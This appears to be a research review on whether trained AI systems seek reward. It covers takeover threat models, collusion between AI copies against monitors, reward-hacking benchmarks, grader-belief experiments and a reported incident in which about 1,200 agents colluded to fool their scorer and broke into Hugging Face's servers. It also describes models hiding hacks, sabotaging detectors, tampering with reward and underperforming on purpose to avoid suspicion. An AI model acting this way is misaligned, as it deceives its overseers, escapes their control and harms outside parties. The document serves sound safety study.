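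Continued training might make instability less likely, since actions would have to keep earning reward and the system would have less reason to wonder what reward meant. But an ambitious copy could still behave well most of the time and act on its ambitions when it occasionally had the chance. Mallen considers instability the most plausible direct route to catastrophe from AI systems used inside AI companies, but calls all the current routes implausible. If instability did lead to a takeover, the system that took control might no longer care about reward.

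### Copies with separate rewards

Cotra assumes that the copies of Alex would act more or less as one, which seems strange if each copy cares only about its own reward. A copy that gets a high score for finding misconduct in another's work has no reason to protect the culprit. Mallen suggests that Cotra's story might have ended differently if Magma had used copies of Alex to monitor each other. Carlsmith likewise expects a reward-seeker to tell humans about a planned takeover if doing so would get it more reward on the episode.

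Rewarding copies for reporting on each other depends on how well humans can judge the reports. Once a system can do harm that humans wouldn't recognise even on careful inspection, the copy watching it may stay silent because it doesn't expect to be believed. The system could also persuade that copy to stay silent, perhaps by promising it a reward once they are in control.

Mallen compares that promise to the decision theory problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a stranded hitchhiker and will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Once in town, a purely selfish hitchhiker has no reason to pay, and a driver who foresees this leaves him behind. Copies that help with a takeover risk, like the driver, getting nothing in return. They are also tempted to leave the dangerous work to others, because if every copy gets the maximum reward afterwards, each does best by avoiding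 the risk of getting caught.

Suppose a monitoring copy expects a reward of 0.9 for reporting a plot, and the plotting copy offers it a reward of 1 for staying silent. If the plot has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the monitor is 90% sure that the plotter would keep its word, the expected reward for silence is $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, and the monitor does better by reporting. But if humans often dismiss true reports, so that the expected reward for reporting is only 0.5, the monitor does better by staying silent.

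Once an AI's plot had succeeded and it controlled the scores, it could reward its helpers with almost no effort, so a little goodwill, or just a habit of honouring good bargains, might be enough to make it keep its word. Mallen therefore takes little comfort from the difficulties of cooperation and calls the arguments for them "very fragile". How real agents behave towards each other is an empirical question, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is part of the evidence.

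A rival human or AI could also make the promise, not just another copy of the same system. The rival would offer a reward-seeker something it wants in return for help against its developers, which Mallen calls manipulation. If developers can satisfy a system with little reward, their enemies can win its help with just as little. In this way, one ambitious AI could recruit many unambitious ones, none of which would have tried to take over alone.

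Mallen also considers rivals who never contact the system. Whoever ends up in power might later reward AI systems that helped, and a system that expected this could start helping in advance. This incentive works only on systems that care about delayed rewards. Carlsmith mentions a stranger version for short-sighted systems, in which an AI suspects that it is in a simulation run by AIs that have already taken over and will reward it immediately for supporting a takeover. Carlsmith considers this highly speculative, partly because the AI would have to conclude that hostile AIs were running the simulation, when it could just as well be humans.

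### Giving the system nearly all it wants

An AI could be asked to make as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space, or to make between three and five by 5 p.m. today. Carlsmith observes that it's much easier to get more than 99% of what the second goal offers without destructive power-seeking. But he adds that even a modest goal could lead a powerful enough system to use enormous resources. For example, a system that wanted to solve one mathematics problem correctly might keep checking its answer on more and more computers.

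Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a desire for reward to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person as long as there is enough to eat, even though it didn't evolve to make people good. Almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly. Mallen argues that developers should treat harmless AI wants similarly, and that refusing to satisfy them creates needless conflict.

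Cotra argued that humans couldn't give Alex the maximum reward all the time and still train it. Mallen proposes separating the reward meant to satisfy Alex from the training that makes it useful. If developers didn't catch Alex undermining them during a task, they would calculate a training update using a reward of 1, but not apply it to the version of Alex that does the work. They would add a small bonus for good performance so that Alex kept trying. This would satisfy Alex only if it wanted the update itself and didn't care whether anyone used the updated model. Developers would have to give up much more to satisfy a system that wanted influence over the company's most important work.

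The threshold formula shows how much such payments could achieve. With $f = 0$, the threshold is $h$, the average reward from humans, so if they pay 0.99, the system has to be more than 99% sure of success. But it will base its decision on what it expects to receive, which may be less than humans have promised. If $t$ is the probability that humans keep paying, and the system expects nothing if they don't, an attempt pays when

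$$p > t \times h$$

If the system sees a 20% chance that humans will stop providing reward, $t$ is 0.8, and a promised reward of 0.99 has an expected value of only about 0.79. The system then expects more reward from a takeover attempt if its chance of success is above about 79%. Increasing the promised reward from 0.99 to 1 would raise that threshold by less than one percentage point, while increasing $t$ from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it by about ten points. The threshold cannot exceed $t$, so a system with an 85% chance of success but only 80% confidence in humans expects to gain from an attempt even if they promise it the maximum reward.

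A longer horizon makes trust more important. Suppose there is a 1% chance each quarter that humans will permanently stop giving the system reward. A system that cares only about the current quarter has a threshold of about 98%. A system that values forty quarters equally expects only about 81% of the maximum reward over that time, so its threshold for a takeover that lasts all forty quarters is also about 81%.

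*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, arrives at a similar condition for AIs that want resources. If an AI valued every additional dollar equally and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. An AI that quickly had enough would be much cheaper. The example in *Risk-Averse AIs* is one that values $w$ dollars at $1 - e^{-0.01w}$, so that money beyond the first few hundred dollars is worth almost nothing to it. If this AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and is 51% sure that humans will pay, it prefers a promised payment of $x$ dollars when

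$$0.51 \times (1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

Paying the AI about \$394, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year, is enough to satisfy it. If copies of the AI don't care about each other's money, each needs its own 10 cents a day. But if the AI is only 49% sure that humans will pay, no amount of money is enough. These figures depend on training producing an AI with roughly these preferences, which the essay proposes but doesn't demonstrate.

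AI systems have good reasons to doubt their developers' promises. Developers control much of what a system sees and believes, and may have deceived it in earlier tests. They may also have less reason to keep a bargain once they no longer need the system's help. Mallen thinks developers would have strong reasons to keep providing the promised rewards, since doing so would take so few resources, but the threshold depends on whether the system believes this.

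Developers would also have to find out what a system wants. Mallen tried this informally with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, by offering it a choice between a guaranteed donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It mostly denied having such preferences. Two attempts are too few to tell whether that was true or the model had learned that admitting to them is a bad idea.

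Even a good bargain could backfire if the system also has a more ambitious goal. Once it had all the reward it wanted, that goal might influence its behaviour more. Mallen compares this to a government that feeds people who are fundamentally opposed to it, giving them more time to organise a rebellion. The risk of losing its reward if caught would still offer some protection.

The bargain also fails if a takeover becomes almost certain to succeed. Mallen calls this route "outcome enforcement". A system that is 99.9% sure of success would do better by taking control of its reward than by accepting a reward of 0.99 from people it completely trusts. In practice it might trust them much less, since the arrival of such powerful AI would probably disrupt the balance of power between people, and it would be unclear who would control the system's reward. To accept the bargain, a system that cares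 about the long term would also have to believe that humans will keep respecting its wishes after they have built far more powerful systems to replace it.

Mallen shares some of the scepticism about whether wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate a system to take over the world, because that goal is so unambitious. Mallen replies only that force might still be more reliable than leaving the reward to humans. Mallen also doubts that AI systems would still be fitness-seekers by the time they could take over easily. Competition between motives, or the system's own reflection, might already have replaced the wish for reward with a more ambitious goal. If AI labour became plentiful enough, developers might also shape an AI's thinking directly, without relying on rewards.

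### Early warnings and Potemkin work

A system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, so its misbehaviour should be visible while the system is still weak. Developers could elicit that misbehaviour with the honest tests already described. In a version that Carlsmith discusses, they give a system control over every part of its own scoring, in a setting they can contain, and see whether it gives itself the maximum score. Unlike a trap, this test doesn't rely on fooling the system.

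A reward-seeker should also be willing to show what it can do. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. The developers may not know how to do this, but they can easily see whether it worked and reward the AI if it did. A reward-seeker therefore has no reason to hide its ability, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose so that people underestimate it.

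These tests work only if the system believes it will get the reward. Mallen notes that the system could suspect its developers of planning to interrupt the test and punish it, especially if they have done so before. Training against bad results could also teach the system not to believe such offers.

Developers who find a problem may not stop. Mallen describes a "triple bind" in which a company can use a system it knows is misaligned, train away the warning signs and risk only hiding the problem, or fall behind its competitors. Repeatedly removing systems that fail the tests could leave one that wants above all to stay in use. Such a system would turn down the reward in an honest test because accepting could get it replaced. It might also cover up another copy's misconduct if exposure could lead the company to withdraw every copy.

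The warnings may also be too mild to change anyone's plans. Current systems already write expected answers into their code and play down problems in their work, and companies still use them. People might get used to the behaviour as it gradually worsens, and each incident could look like an ordinary mistake.

Poor work that looks good could be dangerous even without an attempted takeover. Mallen calls it "Potemkin work" and considers it perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking. A system that aims to score well tries hard only where someone might check. Companies can often check with a benchmark whether a new method makes AI more capable, but checking whether a plan for controlling future systems will work is much harder. A company that relied on AI for both kinds of research could therefore make rapid progress on capabilities while its safety work only appeared to keep up.

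Carlsmith is less pessimistic. He expects much of the important safety research on roughly human-level systems to consist of fairly straightforward experiments whose results people can check. He also thinks that research meant only to impress its judges is less dangerous than research by a schemer that wants it to fail. He compares the first to a program that impresses a manager but is full of bugs, and the second to a program written to embezzle the company's money.

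Poor work might give people more time if it slowed AI development as a whole. Mallen expects it to hurt safety research more than capabilities research, but thinks the delay could be useful if people were doing the necessary safety work themselves. If they had handed that work to AI, they might no longer know what was happening inside their company. Later systems could then take control with very little force, by steering the company's work while its managers kept approving reports that looked good.

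## Whether current training produces reward-seeking: the experiments

All of Mallen's routes to a loss of control begin with a system that cares about doing well in training. Researchers can partly test whether developers are already building such systems. Most published numbers measure how often AI agents cheat, because cheating is easier to observe than motives.

### How often current models cheat

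In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also vary a lot within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

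Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. These averages can hide differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did the task badly, but it may never have thought about a score.

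Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a different definition in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026. It counted a model as cheating on a cybersecurity test if the model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat without being prompted to. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI used a language model to find cheating in the transcripts, and treats its counts as minimums because that model can miss cases.

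*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by building detectable hacks into the tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This makes the count of planted hacks more reliable, but an agent might still find others.

How often a model cheats also depends on what it has just seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that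 had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A benchmark that runs each agent alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

### Why a cheating rate doesn't reveal a motive

In June 2026 METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run on the same test software. By November, its successor GPT-6.2 Sol scored only 1.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests are too different to show how much the models improved. Even a large improvement could mean either that OpenAI trained a model that is no longer inclined to cheat, or that it trained one that is better at recognising what testers look for.

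A low cheating rate is consistent with an honest model but also with a reward-seeker that expects careful checks, and a high rate could come from narrow habits alone. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from a warning it quotes about higher-stakes settings. The warning is reasonable, but a model that doesn't cheat on low-stakes tasks may still be dangerous, like Cotra's hypothetical model Alex, which would have passed Gray Swan's tests.

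One of Vaid's experiments comes closer to testing motives. It showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label, marking it as accepted for some and rejected for others. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was marked accepted, but most also copied it when it was marked rejected. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to repeat something that had just failed, so much of this behavior looks like imitation. The label made some difference, which fits reward-seeking but also fits an agent that takes "accepted" to mean that the people in charge don't mind.

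### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In a July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers couldn't just tell a model in its instructions what the grader wanted, because capable models often suspect they are being tested. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of fake news articles, academic papers, company memos and other documents that all assumed some invented fact was true. They then trained the model under study to predict this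 text, the same way it had earlier learned from ordinary text.

The invented facts were mostly about programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. Both work, so a model has little reason of its own to choose one over the other. One fake document claimed that solutions with comprehensions passed 96% of the grader's quality checks. The other two choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors smoothly and code that stops as soon as one occurs.

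In early experiments, the researchers changed one belief at a time, which made the results hard to interpret. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After reading that EU law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

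The final design sets the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. The grader gap is the difference in how often they use comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants comprehensions, users want loops}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants loops, users want comprehensions})$$

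If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A gap of zero means neither side has more influence, and a negative gap means users have more.

A gap in percentage points can't grow much when a model already uses one style almost all the time. For their main results, the researchers therefore converted each rate $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as a rise from 95% to 98%.

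Besides users, the researchers set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act". They call these parties authorities. The law serves as a control because it has no natural role in a programming test, so they expected models to respond to it least. They also set the three other authorities against each other. If training made a model more responsive to the grader specifically, the gaps between the grader and the other authorities should grow, while the gaps among those three stay about the same.

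### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 altered copies, covering every pair of authorities and every style choice in both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

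All three gaps between the grader and another authority grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other authorities stayed small or changed much less. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise. On real-world programming exercises and tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap grew for some pairs of authorities, but for others the change was uncertain or slightly negative.

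Later checkpoints might simply have learned more from the fake documents. The stable gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out on their own, because a model that treats users and leadership equally will show no gap however well it has learned what each wants. The researchers separately checked this explanation and several others, such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the results.

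They then tested honesty instead of style. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
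|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader would reward. In one transcript selected by the researchers, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and decided to lie. In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. The difference in honesty was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

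These results strongly support one of Cotra's premises, that reinforcement learning can make a model act on what its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. They are harder to reconcile with the view that training only builds habits, because a habit of finishing tasks would have led the late checkpoint to break its promise whichever belief it held.

The experiment doesn't show that the late checkpoint passes Turner's stricter test, which requires a system to choose reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, although this meant leaving the job unfinished. That is above the threshold, but the early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time under the same belief, and the researchers suspect that the fake documents made both checkpoints more honest by discussing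 honesty at length. Turner's test also requires varied tasks and attempts to influence the reward signal itself, which this experiment didn't measure.

The study also can't distinguish a system that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else, because both would respond to beliefs about the grader. It doesn't measure how far ahead the model looks, either. This checkpoint may have cared only about the task in front of it, in which case everything in the previous section about short-sighted systems would apply.

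The results come from a single training run, mostly on short and fairly simple tasks. They also come from a model that had not yet had safety training, so they don't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would have behaved.

### Does cheating teach a model to seek reward?

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether a large grader gap indicates reward-seeking. They first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, each version always favoured the authority it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers think they hadn't trained this version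 thoroughly enough, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Redwood rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both models learned to get around the tests. With gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python problems rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. The fake documents never mentioned the tricks the cheating model had learned in training, so the model seems to have picked up a more general tendency to please the grader.

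With Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This difference between the models fits Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly. The fake documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less effect on a Chinese model. Kimi may also have learned mostly narrow tricks, as Turner would expect. The two results suggest that learning to cheat can make a model seek reward, but that the effect can be much weaker in some models than in others.

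*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It found no increase in reward-seeking.

This null result counts against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because a less capable model may understand less about its grader. The Olmo and o3 runs may also have differed in length, variety and difficulty. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method needs adjusting.

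Nobody has yet explained why the effect appears in one run and not in another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. Using it on runs like these might show whether varied tasks and graders' mistakes matter as much as the behavioural selection model predicts.

### Thinking about graders without mentioning them

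On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A model can therefore act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and its actions don't always match what it wrote beforehand.

Anthropic has looked for such beliefs in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarise results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on the model's testing. A monitor that read the model's internal activity during training detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the instructions never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. Early versions of the model also speculated openly about what a grader might check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

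The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from tasks that were hard to cheat on, and that this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

This supports Cohen's view that a capable system has good reasons to work out where its reward comes from. It also counts against the expectation that a model will go through training without ever thinking about reward. But a model can know about a grader without wanting its approval. The fall in reward shows that the representation affected behaviour, but the representation could have helped the model understand what a task required as well as helping it cheat. Suppressing part of a network can also damage other abilities.

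### From small hacks to worse behaviour

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that learns to cheat in small ways will go on to do something more serious. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks, each of which let it cheat in a more serious way than the last. In the first task, the model could tell users what they wanted to hear about politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, which the researchers kept out of training, the model could change the code that calculated its own reward.

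The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about once in 730. In 7 of those cases it also tried to hide what it had done. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never did it in 100,000 attempts. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

This was early evidence for Cotra's claim that a system can apply what it learned about reward to a new situation. But the rates were far below those of a system that reliably seizes its reward, and the researchers had deliberately ordered the tasks so that each would prepare the model for the next. The model's behavior might also look the same whether it planned how to get a good score or made a lucky guess.

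Anthropic's next major study on the question, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), used some of the company's real training tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through documents like those in the OpenAI and Apollo study, then trained it on programming tasks they knew it could cheat on.

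The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it started to behave badly on tests unrelated to its programming tasks. The Decoder reports that the model considered harmful goals and cooperated with imagined bad actors. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. The detectors it produced were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

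The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences shape how it responds in conversation. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating.

The most informative result came from changing one line of the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the programming tasks, but it misbehaved 75% to 90% less elsewhere. Strictly forbidding cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude.

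Both versions of the model earned reward by cheating, so if they had learned only to do whatever scores well, permission to cheat shouldn't have mattered so much. What they learned seems to have depended on whether cheating broke the rules. This supports Turner's advice to ask what kind of thinking a reward strengthens.

Much of the bad behaviour wasn't reward-seeking, since helping an imagined criminal or sabotaging a detector brought the model no reward in those tests. The study therefore supports Cotra's broader worry, that rewarding the wrong behaviour could produce dangerous motives of many kinds, more than the specific prediction of a system that wants reward. It also can't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks where cheating would work. Anthropic doesn't consider these models truly dangerous, since normal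 safety tests can still catch them, but it warns that this could change with more capable models.

Some of the effect may come from what a model reads about AI systems. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but gave no examples of it. This could make cheating more or less common, depending on what the documents claimed. The result fits Turner's suggestion that models may imitate the reward-seeking AI systems they have read about. To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents that described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models responded.

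### What happens when training penalises the evidence

Cotra predicted that penalties for bad behaviour would teach Alex to avoid getting caught, and eventually to wait until nobody could punish it. In October 2026, Google published a test of a small part of this prediction.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the ones that produce its public models, in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

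To illustrate how these percentages could combine, suppose that the model began with 1,000 hacks and that this number rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall in wording is therefore a very misleading measure of how much the behaviour improved.

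Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall. OpenAI researchers had found something similar in 2025, when a model they penalised for writing about its plans to cheat learned to hide those plans and kept cheating.

The result fits Cotra's claim that a penalty can remove the evidence of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. But in Cotra's scenario, Alex stops misbehaving until it can win, whereas Google's model kept hacking throughout. The model may not have been trying to hide anything, since training could have made certain words less likely without the model knowing there was a penalty. The penalty also applied to the model's words, while Magma would penalise Alex's actions.

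Anthropic found that safety training improved a model's conversations but not its work as an agent. This is relevant to reward-seeking because the improvement appeared mainly where people had been giving the scores. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training may do more to change a model's beliefs about what its graders reward than to change what the model wants. Neither result involves a model that waited for a better opportunity.

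The closest example so far is a single case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, but it deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up some of its score to avoid being caught is the kind of trade-off Cotra expects, but on a far smaller scale than behaving well for years while preparing to take control.

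## Whether agents would cooperate to capture their evaluation: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A takeover would probably need many AI systems to work together, and a system that cares only about its own score has little obvious reason to help another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI did work together without permission, and they spent much of their effort deceiving the program they thought would score them.

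Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did and what they wrote about it. OpenAI gives its own explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Five days in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate the share of impossible tasks at roughly 30–40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

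OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its customers' versions.

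On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI says 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and warned the others that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Agents that had already seen their flag without doing the task called themselves "poisoned", because they expected to fail whatever they did next. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to get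 past the check they expected, and OpenAI calls the whole effort "a failed metagame".

Dozens or even hundreds of agents joined each of the main projects to mislead the scorer or interfere with it. One agent acted as a coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The agents also developed rules for asking each other to wait and for vetoing a plan. These often worked, but agents sometimes ignored them and got in each other's way.

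On 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 took part in all. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't realize its own agents were involved until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

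### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message channel between 7 and 13 July. An earlier selection covered only about 30%, and they substantially revised their report after OpenAI supplied the rest. The agreed dates excluded the agents' first unauthorised messages, which OpenAI traced to training in May, and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

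The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This was a problem because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about the text, but that they stand by their findings.

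We have much better evidence for the scale of the cooperation than for the motives behind it. The message count comes from the channel itself, but most of what we know about motives comes from one AI system's interpretation of what others wrote.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had their AI analysts label why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, all of them during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

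| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task was about | 25 |
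| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to pick each agent's main motive, they chose targeting the scorer for about 60% of agents and looking for solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but it also says many agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. Those agents already had the answer but lacked a way to make the scorer accept it.

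The agents' focus on the scorer fits the takeover argument well. They had instructions to use only the intended weakness, so they knew that a flag obtained any other way wasn't a solution, but they tried to make it look like one. They treated the scoring process as something they could study and change, like the hypothetical systems that Cotra and Cohen describe.

The agents also acted on a false belief about the grader. The check they feared didn't exist in OpenAI's version, so it can't have rewarded or punished anything they did during these tests. Højmark and colleagues had to train false beliefs into their models to see whether behaviour would follow them, whereas these agents acquired one by reading a paper. The comparison isn't exact, because the instructions also warned agents that they would fail if they used another method. An agent could have worried about the check because it took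 that warning seriously, even though it wasn't following the instructions.

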